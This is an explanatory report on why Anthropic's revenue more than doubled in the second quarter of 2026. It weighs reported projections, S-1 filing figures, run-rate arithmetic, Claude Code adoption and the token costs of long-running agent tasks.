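# Why Anthropic's Revenue More Than Doubled in the Second Quarter of 2026

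## What was reported, and how Anthropic earns its revenue

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude family of AI models and sells access to them. Former executives and researchers from OpenAI, now its main competitor, founded it in 2021. In the second quarter of 2026 (April to June), its revenue was $11.555 billion, up from $4.731 billion in the previous quarter. Almost six weeks before the quarter ended, when the revenue figure was still only a forecast, the press attributed the increase to demand for AI that writes software.

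### The May projection

On May 20, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, up about 130% from $4.8 billion in the first quarter. The Journal had reviewed projections that Anthropic gave investors during a funding round, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic On Track for First Operating Profit as Revenue Surges* (2026), a trade-press summary of the story. CNBC's *Anthropic set to hit $10.9 billion in revenue during second quarter* (2026) gave the same revenue figures that day, citing one person whom CNBC did not name because the details were private. Quartz (2026) noted that Reuters had its own source for the projected operating profit of $559 million. Anthropic later reported a profit of $974 million in a filing.

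All of these reports are based on one forecast that Anthropic prepared and showed to potential funders. The Journal cautioned that the accounting methods behind it were unclear, since Anthropic did not yet have to report as a public company does. Much of the later coverage omitted that caveat, but Analytics Drift's *Anthropic Projects First Profitable Quarter With $10.9 Billion in Q2 Revenue* (2026) includes it.

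The Decoder's *Anthropic is about to become the first profitable AI lab* gives the fullest summary of the causes reported in the Journal's story. According to the summary, the main driver was Anthropic's coding tools, which companies worldwide had adopted in large numbers since the start of the year. "Agentic" use of Claude, in which it works alone on tasks for longer periods, also contributed. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. Demand at times exceeded Anthropic's compute, the computing capacity it needs to train and run its models, so the company throttled access for some users and signed new data-centre deals.

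PYMNTS also called coding tools the primary growth driver. It mentioned agents only to say that Claude had drawn attention for handling "agentic commerce", which is a narrower topic and doesn't explain the growth. Neither summary gives a dollar figure for either cause or names a source for the ranking.

Other outlets were more guarded. CNBC did not credit coding with the jump. It mentioned Anthropic's early success with large enterprises and quoted an April statement in which the company said that enterprise and developer demand, along with a "sharp rise" in consumer use, had strained its infrastructure. That statement was about infrastructure rather than revenue, but it is the only account of where demand came from that any of these reports attributes to Anthropic by name, and it does not single out coding. Quartz wrote that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had driven growth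 "in part", and also cited a rise in consumer use. An opinion piece in Analytics Drift, however, called enterprise adoption of Claude Code the main driver. The popular explanation began as a ranking without numbers, and not all reporters working on the same day adopted it.

### The figures that replaced the projection

In August, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) reported a result in place of the earlier forecast, citing investor documents seen by Bloomberg News. According to the documents, revenue was "more than $11.5 billion" in the second quarter, compared with $4.73 billion in the first quarter and $787 million in the second quarter of 2025. The figures were preliminary and open to revision.

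Anthropic gave firmer numbers on October 26, when it filed its S-1, the registration document a company must lodge with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. The filing showed revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, against $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Anthropic amended the document a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) uses the amended version and gives second-quarter revenue of $11,555 million and a half-year total of $16,286 million. The interim accounts are unaudited, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual warning that the prospectus is incomplete and may change.

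Subtracting second-quarter revenue from the half-year total, both as filed, leaves $4.731 billion for the first quarter, in line with the August documents. Revenue therefore rose by $6.824 billion, or 144%, from the first quarter to the second. Second-quarter revenue beat the May projection by $655 million, about 6%. Many headlines instead compared the second quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, over which revenue grew more than fourteenfold.

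The table compares the jump with growth in other quarters. The comparison also uses revenue for all of 2025, which was nearly $4.6 billion according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese report on the confidential draft prospectus that Reuters had obtained. In the table, "about" marks revenue figures based on rounded totals, and all percentages are calculated.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Basis of the revenue figure |
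|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | about $0.37 billion | – | Half-year total less the second quarter |
| April–June 2025 | $0.787 billion | about 110% | Investor documents, August 2026 |
| July–September 2025 | $1.382 billion | 76% | Amended S-1 |
| October–December 2025 | about $2.05 billion | about 50% | Full-year total less the first nine months |
| January–March 2026 | $4.731 billion | about 130% | Half-year total less the second quarter |
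| April–June 2026 | $11.555 billion | 144% | Amended S-1 |

Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled in a single quarter before, in the spring of 2025 and again in the first months of 2026. In percentage terms, revenue grew only slightly faster in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, but the dollar increase alone exceeded Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025. Developments from April onward, such as a new model or data centre, can explain at most part of this growth, because revenue was already growing almost as fast in January.

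### What Anthropic sells and how it charges

Anthropic's S-1 divides its products into three parts (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). The Claude Platform is for customers who build their own applications and agents on Claude, such as a retailer's customer-service bot. Claude Code is a coding agent that plans, writes, tests and debugs software. Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released as a research preview in January 2026, is an agent for office work that reads files, moves between applications and carries out multi-step tasks for people who never see the code underneath. Anthropic has no advertising business (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so its revenue has to come from the people and companies that use Claude.

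Customers who build on the Claude Platform connect their software to Claude through an API and pay by the token, which is a short word or part of one. Prices are set per million tokens, with a higher rate for the text that comes out than for the text that goes in. OpenAI charges the same way, and The Decoder lists its GPT-5.5 rates as $5 per million tokens in and $30 per million out. At those rates, a job that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs $1.60. If an agent takes ten times as many steps to do the job, and reads and writes as much at each step, the job costs $16.

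Revenue can double in three months without a matching increase in customers if existing customers use more. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said that customers deploy more agents, the agents complete more steps, and each task consumes more tokens, which increases what customers pay Anthropic. He called the revenue repeatable but not necessarily contractual. Bills can rise or fall with usage without anyone signing or cancelling a contract.

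Individual subscribers, by contrast, pay a fixed monthly price for plans such as Claude Pro and Claude Max, which limit use. A subscriber who uses Claude more brings in no extra revenue until they move to a more expensive plan, so revenue from these plans grows mainly with the number of subscribers. Companies buy a seat for each employee and may pay usage charges on top. The usage charges can be small. Claude Enterprise users who do not write code bring in less than $75 a month on average, according to Rijo's article on the S-1 as a product document.

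Anthropic also sells Claude through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It counts the full price of these sales as revenue and records the platform's cut as a marketing expense. According to 龙, Reuters put that cut at about 16 cents on the dollar for 2025, when 47% of revenue came through Amazon and Google. OpenAI has told investors and staff that this practice inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic responds that it sets the price and delivers the service, so accounting rules require it to report the full amount. The dispute affects the size of Anthropic's revenue much more than its growth. If the accounting method and the marketplaces' share both stayed the same between the first and second quarters, subtracting the platforms' cut would not change the 144% growth rate.

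Anthropic's products do not each have their own payment method. A programmer may pay for Claude Code through a flat subscription or by the token, and a firm that builds its own coding assistant on the Claude Platform is buying coding help without using Claude Code. Even a complete record of how customers paid would therefore not be enough to determine what they used Claude for.

### Run-rate revenue

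Most of the revenue figures that circulated about Anthropic before the S-1 were run rates. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year, for example one month's sales multiplied by 12. According to an unnamed source of the financial commentary service Reuters Breakingviews, Anthropic's run rate is 13 times the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, plus 12 times monthly subscription income. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced this formula on his blog.

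Anthropic announced on April 6 that its run rate had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. In late May, it announced that the rate had crossed $47 billion earlier that month. Willison (2026) collected these statements in a second post. By the end of July, the rate had topped $65 billion, according to a Reuters source cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says*.

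None of these figures can be compared directly with a quarter's revenue. Dividing a run rate by four converts it from a year to three months, but the result is still based only on the last few weeks of sales. A quarter's revenue is the total for thirteen weeks, including the early ones when sales were lower. The difference is small for a company that grows slowly, but it was large for Anthropic. Its first-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $18.9 billion, while the run rate it announced six days after that quarter ended was above $30 billion.

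Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*, ran the same check on the second quarter and found a close match, since four quarters at $11.5 billion make $46 billion and the May run rate was $47 billion. She took this as a sign that the figures were consistent. They are, but they match this closely largely because May is the middle of the quarter, when a fast-growing company's run rate is near its average for the quarter. April's run rate would have implied quarterly revenue of $7.5 billion, and July's more than $16 billion.

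The April run rate, which Anthropic said had "surpassed $30 billion", reflects sales in roughly the four weeks before the announcement, mostly in March. If sales had stayed at that level from April to June, second-quarter revenue would have been about $7.5 billion, nearly 60% above the first quarter. By this rough calculation, about two-fifths of the $6.8 billion increase was in place when the quarter began. The estimate assumes that run rate and filed revenue follow the same accounting, which Anthropic's announcements do not establish, and it uses $30 billion although the reported run rate was above that. It is still good enough to show that the causes of the second quarter's jump lie partly in February and March.

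### What the S-1 breaks down

Reporters have quoted totals in detail from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but they have not given a dollar figure for Claude Code, Claude Cowork or the Claude Platform, or stated outright that the filing lacks one. A split of revenue by product would settle much of the argument over what drove the quarter. So far, no reported figure from the filing supports the claim that coding tools did.

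Revenue has been reported by quarter, but not by kind of work. The draft prospectus gave the portion that came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, but only for 2025 as a whole, not for the second quarter of 2026. More than 11,900 customers brought in at least $100,000 each over the twelve months to September 30, 2026, a period that ends three months after the quarter. The closest figure to a division by kind of work is the under-$75 average for Claude Enterprise users who do not write code. It suggests that the heavy spending happens elsewhere, but without a count of those users, it can't be converted into a share of revenue.

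The three remaining explanations have to be tested less directly. If coding tools drove the growth, as the Journal reported, software work should make up a large part of the new revenue, and the surge should follow the spread of Claude Code and similar tools through companies from January onward. The second explanation is that Claude worked longer as an agent on each task and used more tokens, whether or not the task was programming. This is hard to distinguish from the coding explanation because Claude Code is itself an agent, but if it is right, customers should also have spent more on work other than software. The third explanation is a combination of capacity, price and timing: Anthropic gained the compute to serve customers it had been throttling, the same request came to cost more, and growth from late in the first quarter counted in full only in the second. In that case, revenue could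 have risen steeply even if demand for Claude had changed little since March.

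## The case that coding tools drove the growth

The coding explanation rests on more than the ranking in the Journal's story. The strongest version starts with software developers, who use far more Claude per person than other office workers do and whose employers were the first to buy it for whole departments. Coding agents became good enough for daily work at the end of 2025. Over the following months, companies went from having a few enthusiasts to having entire engineering teams use the agents, each developer gave them more of the job, and employers paid for much of the extra use through metered billing. This explanation covers both Claude Code and other companies' coding tools that run on Claude, because Anthropic earns money from both.

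### Who credits coding

Anthropic features Claude Code prominently in its S-1, writing that the product "shifted the market's understanding of what an AI system could do" (quoted by Rijo). 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese article on the filing, reports a similar passage in which Anthropic presents Claude Code as the most concrete example of autonomous AI work. Both are claims about influence rather than revenue, and a company about to sell shares will naturally emphasize its best-known product.

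When Morningstar asked what was driving the revenue growth, Harrison Rolfes, a senior analyst at the data firm PitchBook, replied that "Claude Code is the biggest catalyst". In his June research note, *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), he put Claude's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one coding benchmark at 10.6 percentage points, but expected such leads to fade within a year or so. He argued that Claude Code protects Anthropic because large companies have built it into the automated systems that test and release their software, and a rival with a slightly better model can't easily replace it. He also warned that if companies stop increasing their spending on coding, Anthropic's revenue base will narrow before it has broadened. Morningstar owns PitchBook, and Rolfes is the source for both the interview and the note, so they amount to one opinion.

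SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells estimates of AI companies' finances, also linked Anthropic's success to Claude Code. In *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) wrote that a clear winner in making money from AI models emerged in 2026 "as Claude Code took the software development world by storm". Their firm estimates Anthropic's revenue by product and type of customer, so they had more information than most reporters. But they published on July 8, a month before any second-quarter result was public.

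In the interview, Rolfes said that besides coding, enterprise customers in general and the heavier use of agents also drove the growth, but he did not say how much each contributed.

### From research preview to $2.5 billion

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and made it generally available in May. OpenAI released a command-line coding agent in April and a cloud version in May, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude Code had reached $1 billion of run-rate revenue in November, six months after its general release.

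When Anthropic announced its funding round on February 12, 2026, Claude Code's run rate had passed $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year, and its weekly users had doubled since January 1, ITPro's *Anthropic says $30bn funding round will help ‘fuel’ frontier AI research* reported. A news story carried by LexisNexis added that business subscriptions to Claude Code had quadrupled since the start of the year and that enterprises supplied over half of its revenue. Philippe Laffont, whose investment firm Coatue co-led the round, said Anthropic's focus on "agentic coding and enterprise-grade AI systems" had sped up adoption.

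Claude Code's users doubled in those six weeks and its revenue somewhat more than doubled, so revenue per user cannot have risen much unless the figures were heavily rounded. The growth came mainly from more people using the product. This favours the coding explanation over the idea that each task had become longer, at least for January and early February.

Anthropic disclosed run rates for the whole company over the same period. Willison's *Anthropic acquires Bun* compares the $1 billion with the company-wide figure, which rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $7 billion in October. The table extends his comparison to February.

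| Date | Claude Code's run rate | Anthropic's total run rate | Claude Code's share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1 billion | $7 billion (October) | about 14% |
| Start of 2026 | about $1.25 billion at most (calculated) | about $9 billion | about 14% at most |
| February 12, 2026 | over $2.5 billion | $14 billion | about 18% |

Claude Code's revenue grew faster than the rest of Anthropic's, but it still made up less than a fifth of the total. Between New Year and February 12, total run-rate revenue rose by about $5 billion. About a quarter of that increase came from Claude Code and the rest from other sales.

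Rolfes used the February figure in his June note, adding only that it was growing, and was still citing it in the Morningstar interview, after the second-quarter result had come out. A run rate of $2.5 billion equals $625 million a quarter, and the second quarter's increase was almost eleven times that. Claude Code may well have grown enough by June to supply a large part of the increase, but the published milestones stop too early to show it. Crediting coding with most of the increase means assuming either that Claude Code grew very steeply after February or that a lot of coding revenue came from elsewhere.

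### Why companies bought coding first

Code is easier to check than most office work. According to Sacra, Claude Code runs tests on its own changes before a developer reviews them, and if a test fails, it can try again first. A draft contract or a marketing plan has no such test, so a person has to read each one, and the time this takes limits how much work a company can hand over. A software team can run an agent on many tasks at once and review only the finished work.

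Developers also needed few new tools. They work with text files and typed commands, which a language model can read and write directly, and Claude Code runs in the terminal, where many of them already type those commands. Office work, by contrast, is spread across spreadsheets, email and web applications with buttons to click. Claude Cowork, which can operate such programs, arrived almost a year after Claude Code's preview. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic planned to develop strong coding abilities first, since these let a model use other tools well, and to try products out on technical customers before offering them more broadly.

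Then there is pay. Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, pointed out that coding agents use vastly more tokens than chat and that the people who rely on them every day are very well paid. A large bill for Claude can therefore look small beside the salary of the person who runs it up. Claude Code costs large companies about $13 a day for each programmer, according to Rojas (2026), in *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer*. Suppose a developer costs an employer $200,000 a year in pay and benefits, or about $770 per working day. Claude Code then adds 1.7%, and it covers its cost if it saves the developer eight minutes a day. For a clerical worker who costs $50,000, the same $13 adds almost 7%, and the tool has to save more than half an hour. (The salaries are assumptions, chosen to show the scale.)

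Developers also helped to sell the product. According to 华尔街见闻's summary of the S-1, Anthropic says Claude has spread largely without a sales campaign, as developers and other professionals began using it on their own and then pressed their organisations to adopt it. Colleagues trust developers to judge technical tools, and Anthropic regards their approval as the basis for reaching other employees. A product that spreads this way can go from one team to a whole company without a long purchasing process, which helps to explain how revenue could grow so fast in early 2026.

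These reasons explain why software came first, but they do not show that it was still the only source of growth by the second quarter. Anthropic writes in the S-1, as quoted by Rijo, that adoption of Cowork "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". Cowork was released in January 2026, so that point falls in the spring of that year, although fast adoption of a new product does not necessarily bring in much money.

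### Coding products that run on Claude

Claude Code's run rate leaves out a good deal of Anthropic's coding revenue. Developers also use Claude inside Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, whose makers buy it through the API. Vercel, which helps developers build websites, uses Claude itself and also offers it to its customers. Anthropic books all of these sales as use of its models rather than as Claude Code revenue.

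Anthropic's sales to other companies' coding tools were once very large. Willison cites a VentureBeat story from August 2025 in which unnamed sources said that Cursor and GitHub Copilot accounted for $1.2 billion of Anthropic's revenue, then running at $4 billion a year. Those two buyers therefore made up 30% of the total, three months before Claude Code reached its first billion. If they were still buying at that rate in November, their spending plus Claude Code's revenue would have been $2.2 billion, close to a third of Anthropic's October total and more than twice Claude Code's revenue. The sum mixes figures from different months, but it shows how far Claude Code's revenue can understate what Anthropic earns from coding.

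It is less clear whether this indirect route grew in the second quarter. Willison thinks Anthropic is cutting out the middlemen, since Claude Code competes directly with both products. Sacra reports that Cursor has reduced its dependence on Claude by building its own model, Composer 2.5, from one that the Chinese company Moonshot AI lets others download and adapt. When a developer leaves Cursor for Claude Code, Claude Code's revenue rises but Cursor pays Anthropic less, so part of Claude Code's growth is revenue that Anthropic used to receive through Cursor. Anthropic loses that revenue altogether if the developer stays with Cursor and switches to Cursor's own model.

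Anyone making the strong version of the coding case therefore can't just add Claude Code's fast growth to an unchanged $1.2 billion from Cursor and Copilot. That figure was most of a year old when the second quarter began, and the revenue could have risen or fallen substantially by then.

### What a coding user spends

The S-1 contains one direct comparison between people who code with Claude and people who do not, which 华尔街见闻 quotes most fully. In the third quarter of 2026, Claude Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Claude Enterprise users on Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, or up to about $1,500 a month each.

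The figures describe individual people with a Claude Enterprise account, not customers, which in Anthropic's usage are organisations. They compare average spending among everyone who does not code with spending by only the heaviest coders. (The article does not say whether the 5% is a share of Claude Code users or of all Enterprise users.) The summary at the top of the same article omits the restriction to the heaviest coders and says that Enterprise users of Claude Code in general spend 20 times what ordinary users spend, which would be a far more striking finding. Anthropic's comparison, as reported, gives no separate figure for the heaviest non-coding users, some of whom presumably also spend many times the average.

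The gap appears smaller for the typical programmer. At Rojas's figure of $13 a day and about 22 working days a month, Claude Code costs about $280 a month per developer, nearly four times the $75 ceiling for users who do not code. The two numbers come from different periods and may not cover the same companies, so the ratio is rough, but the gap is still wide. It is much wider for heavy users, five of whom spend as much as 100 colleagues who do not code.

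At $75 a month, a user brings in $225 a quarter. To produce the second quarter's whole $6.8 billion increase, Anthropic would have needed about 30 million new users at that rate, all paying from the first day of April. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, by Sacra's count, so adding 30 million users would take over 60 such agreements in one quarter. Programmers at $13 a day would each bring in about $845 a quarter, so it would take around 8 million of them, or 1.5 million of the heaviest coders, at $1,500 a month.

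Ordinary office seats, then, cannot have produced more than a small part of the jump. This supports the case for coding, even if the $75 average was somewhat different in the spring. But the comparison covers only coders and office workers who use Anthropic's own apps, and leaves out customers who use the API for work other than coding. A retailer's customer-service bot, for example, may use tokens around the clock without anyone at the retailer having a Claude Enterprise account, and its bill appears in neither group.

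### Surveys of the coding market

The best-known estimate of Anthropic's share of the coding market is 54%. It comes from a November 2025 survey of 495 decision-makers at US enterprises by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) cites this estimate and another from the same survey, that Anthropic took 40% of all enterprise spending on language models, up from 12% in 2023. It also notes that Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Menlo therefore gains when others believe that Anthropic leads its market. The survey also records what buyers said they spent, which may differ from what they paid.

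Menlo's 54% is Anthropic's share of the market, but Rolfes uses the number differently. His June note says first that Claude Code has 54% of enterprise coding, and later that Claude powers 54% of coding workflows. He probably took the figure from Menlo. If so, he changed a company's share of a market into one product's share, and then into a share of the work itself. In that case, none of the three versions covers the second quarter, because the survey ended more than four months before the quarter began. A company's revenue can also double while its market share stays the same, if the market doubles.

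The independent data from 2026 doesn't isolate coding. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks what its clients pay for AI in an index that draws on transactions at more than 85,000 US businesses, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Ramp found for the first time that more businesses were paying Anthropic than OpenAI. This is firmer evidence than a survey because it rests on actual payments, and it comes from the second quarter. But the payments don't show whether the buyer is a software team or a legal department, and a count of businesses gives a firm that spends $100 the same weight as one that spends $10 million.

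The more recent numbers on coding come from Anthropic, which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In its account of the study, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. The GitHub figure covers agents from any company, so it shows that the market grew but not how much of the growth was Anthropic's.

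### What changed between March and June

Most of this evidence shows where Anthropic's revenue is concentrated, but coding can explain the jump only if something about it changed during that period. Developers were already the heaviest users in January. If they spent 20 times as much as their colleagues in both March and June, that ratio explains none of the difference between the two months.

Supporters of the coding case can answer that it did, and their best evidence is the cost per developer. The $13 a day that Rojas reports for large companies by spring was up from about $6 some months earlier, and Anthropic raised its own public estimate to match. An extra $7 a day comes to about $455 per developer over a quarter. It would take 15 million existing users to produce $6.8 billion at that rate, but the increase would not have to account for all the growth, because the number of developers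 was growing too. If a company doubles both the number of developers on Claude Code and the amount each one uses, its bill quadruples.

Willison argues that the models Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2025 made coding agents reliable enough for real work, and that companies spent the next six months getting used to the idea. By April, the change was affecting their budgets. His main example is Uber, whose chief technology officer said that the company had used up its AI budget for all of 2026 within a few months, mostly because of Claude Code. Uber had set that budget in 2025, before the tool was good enough for anyone to foresee the demand. Its chief operating officer said that 25% of the company's code changes had gone through Claude Code in the previous quarter, but that he could not yet connect this to more useful features for customers.

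Microsoft, another large buyer, had begun to cancel Claude Code licences. Sources told a reporter at The Verge that cost was one reason, with Microsoft's financial year due to end on June 30. Willison reads both these cancellations and Uber's overspending as signs that customers find the product expensive but still want it. That is a fair reading of Uber but a stretch for Microsoft, whose cancelled licences reduce Anthropic's revenue whatever Microsoft thinks of the product.

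The reply explains the start of the surge better than it explains the quarter. Business subscriptions quadrupled before mid-February, Anthropic's usage study ends in April, and Uber's budget ran out early in the year. This evidence fits the roughly two-fifths of the increase that had occurred by the start of April. For the other three-fifths, the most useful evidence is the rise in cost per developer, though Rojas dates it only to "by spring", so it is unclear how much of the rise came after March. He attributes it to longer, more automated coding sessions in which the model reread whole files and histories at every exchange. Developers were still writing software, but Claude was working longer for them and using more tokens.

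## The case that longer-running agent work drove the growth

The rise in cost per developer fits a second explanation, in which the amount of work each request sets off matters more than the number of programmers. Someone who asks Claude to find and repair a fault in a program pays for every file it opens, every test it runs and every attempt that fails, while someone who asks a question pays for one answer. Reconciling a set of accounts or sorting a thousand customer complaints also takes many steps, and the customer pays for each. On this view, customers gave Claude longer jobs in April to June than in January to March, in software and elsewhere, and paid for the additional tokens.

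Anthropic describes its own business in similar terms. According to 华尔街见闻's summary of the S-1, the company divides AI products into three generations: chatbots, assistants built into a single application, and "virtual collaborators" that accept a goal and work towards it alone for a long time. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, adds that Anthropic eventually wants millions of such agents on assignments that last for weeks. These ambitions come from a document meant to sell shares and are not evidence of what customers did in the spring. But the mechanism behind them is real and simple enough to work out on paper.

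### The agent loop

A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next. Each time a program calls the model, it has to send all the text the model needs, which is known as the context. An agent is a program that does this in a loop. If a developer asks for a failing test to be fixed, the loop runs as follows:

1. The program sends the model the task, some standing instructions and a list of tools, such as opening a file or running a command.
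2. The model replies with a request to use one of the tools, for example to open the file that contains the test.
3. The program carries out the request and adds both the request and the result to the end of the context.
4. The program sends the whole context, now longer, back to the model, which chooses the next step.

The last three steps repeat until the model returns a finished answer or the user stops it. The customer pays for input at every call, so they pay for the task description again at the second call, and for the contents of each file at every call after Claude opens it. A late step therefore costs more than an early one, even if Claude does the same thing in both.

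Suppose the context starts at *c* tokens, each step adds *d* tokens, and the job takes *n* steps. The first call reads *c* tokens, the second *c* + *d*, and the last *c* + (*n* − 1)*d*. Added up, the total input is

*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the second grows roughly with the square of that number. If an agent starts with a context of 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 tokens per step for 50 steps, the first term is 1 million tokens and the second is 2.45 million, for a total of 3.45 million. A single question with the same starting context uses 20,000 tokens, so the agent reads more than 170 times as much for one user request.

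Fifty steps is a realistic number. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of some 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session had about four user prompts, and that each prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. That comes to about 40 actions per session.

Some agents read fewer tokens than the formula gives, because they replace a long context with a summary or hand parts of the job to other agents that start afresh. If five agents did ten steps each, with the same starting context, they would read 1.45 million tokens in total instead of 3.45 million, still more than 70 times as many as for the single question.

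### The price of a long task

With prompt caching, the provider saves the results of processing the part of the context that has not changed since the last call, so the model doesn't process that part again and the customer pays a lower rate for it. *Private Company Research Note*, an unofficial profile of Anthropic's finances, gives the discount as 90% and lists spring 2026 prices for two of the company's model families. The mid-range Sonnet 4 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and the small Haiku 4.5 cost $1 and $5.

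The table applies the input prices to the example. In the 50-step job, Claude reads 118,000 of the 3.45 million tokens for the first time, and these cost the full price. The other 3.33 million are repeats. All the dollar amounts are calculated and exclude any charge for storing text in the cache.

| Input cost | Sonnet 4 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single question | $0.06 | $0.02 |
| 50 steps, no caching | $10.35 | $3.45 |
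| 50 steps, with caching | $1.35 | $0.45 |
| 100 steps, no caching | $35.70 | $11.90 |
| 100 steps, with caching | $4.16 | $1.39 |

Anthropic's larger Opus models cost more. Rolfes told Morningstar that Opus 5, a later model, cost $5 per million input tokens. At that price, the 50-step job costs $17.25 without caching and $2.26 with it.

Caching cuts the price of the job from more than 170 times that of a single question to about 23 times. A gap remains partly because the customer pays full price for the new text, which alone amounts to almost six times the original question. Repeated text still costs a tenth of the normal rate each time, and the amount of it grows with the square of the number of steps. The discount also doesn't apply to what Claude writes. In the session study, Claude wrote about 2,400 words per prompt, or 240 per action, which would add roughly 20 cents to the 50-step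 job on Sonnet. An agent loses the discount if the early part of its context changes or if the cached copy expires between calls.

Even with caching, then, doubling the number of steps triples the cost of input. Lengthening a job by a third, from 50 steps to 67, raises the cached input cost by 58%. If the number of people paying by the token had also grown by 55%, and each had run as many jobs as before at the same prices, revenue from them would have grown by about 145%, almost exactly the growth Anthropic reported. These figures are illustrative, and other combinations would give the same result. Somewhat longer jobs and somewhat more users could therefore explain the growth without a dramatic change in how people worked.

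This argument assumes that the customer pays by the token. Willison, who calls himself a moderately heavy user, calculated in May that his last 30 days of Claude Code would have cost $1,199.79 at API prices, but he was on a $100-a-month plan. Longer jobs for a subscriber like him mainly raise Anthropic's costs. Franzen reports that usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, so longer jobs could have raised revenue across most of Anthropic's business.

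### How much work customers handed over

Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index report, which classified samples of real use, found that 77% of business use through the API was automation, in which the customer hands Claude a task and contributes little or nothing further. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, the figure was about 50%. Most business use of the API therefore already involved handing over whole tasks half a year before the quarter began. For delegation to explain the jump in revenue, its share of use would have had to rise much further, or the tasks themselves would have had to grow.

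Anthropic has since changed its measures, which makes a trend hard to follow. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) introduced new measures, including how much autonomy users give Claude, and applied them to conversations from November 2025. The June edition has data from April and May, which fall in the second quarter. Anthropic (2026) writes there that sessions "now increasingly consist of long-running agentic tasks", whereas most had been conversations a year earlier. This is the company's most direct support for the agent explanation, but Anthropic gives no figure for how much longer the tasks had become.

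The June edition does measure how the products differ. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions also scored higher for autonomy across most kinds of output, by an average of 0.37 points on a scale from one to five. About two-thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more of the work on the same tasks, and the rest because they used Claude Code for different tasks. The comparison supports the agent explanation in one respect, since people handed over more of the job to an agent than to chat even when the job wasn't programming.

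Among chat and Cowork conversations, the kinds of output that involved more autonomy also tended to use more tokens, with a correlation of 0.68. Conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. But this compares different kinds of output at one point in time, so it cannot show that individual customers gave Claude more autonomy in May than in February, or that their bills rose as a result.

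### How long Claude worked

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on duration. It draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and the public API. Anthropic timed each Claude Code turn from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

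The median turn, however, lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, and nearly all the percentiles below the 99th were stable too. If one turn in a thousand had lengthened from 25 minutes to 45 and the others had stayed the same, the average turn would have grown by just over one second. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while Claude Code's user base was doubling. In early 2026, at least, Claude Code was spreading quickly without its ordinary turns getting longer.

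Time is also a poor measure of token use. A faster model does the same work in fewer minutes, and an agent that splits a job among several others can use far more tokens in the same time. The figures also cover only interactive sessions, where a person is at the keyboard. Anthropic's session study also left out non-interactive use, which the company describes there as a substantial share of activity. This category would include jobs that run overnight or start automatically whenever someone changes a program, and one would expect the longest work to be among them. So the published data could miss much of the growth that the agent explanation predicts.

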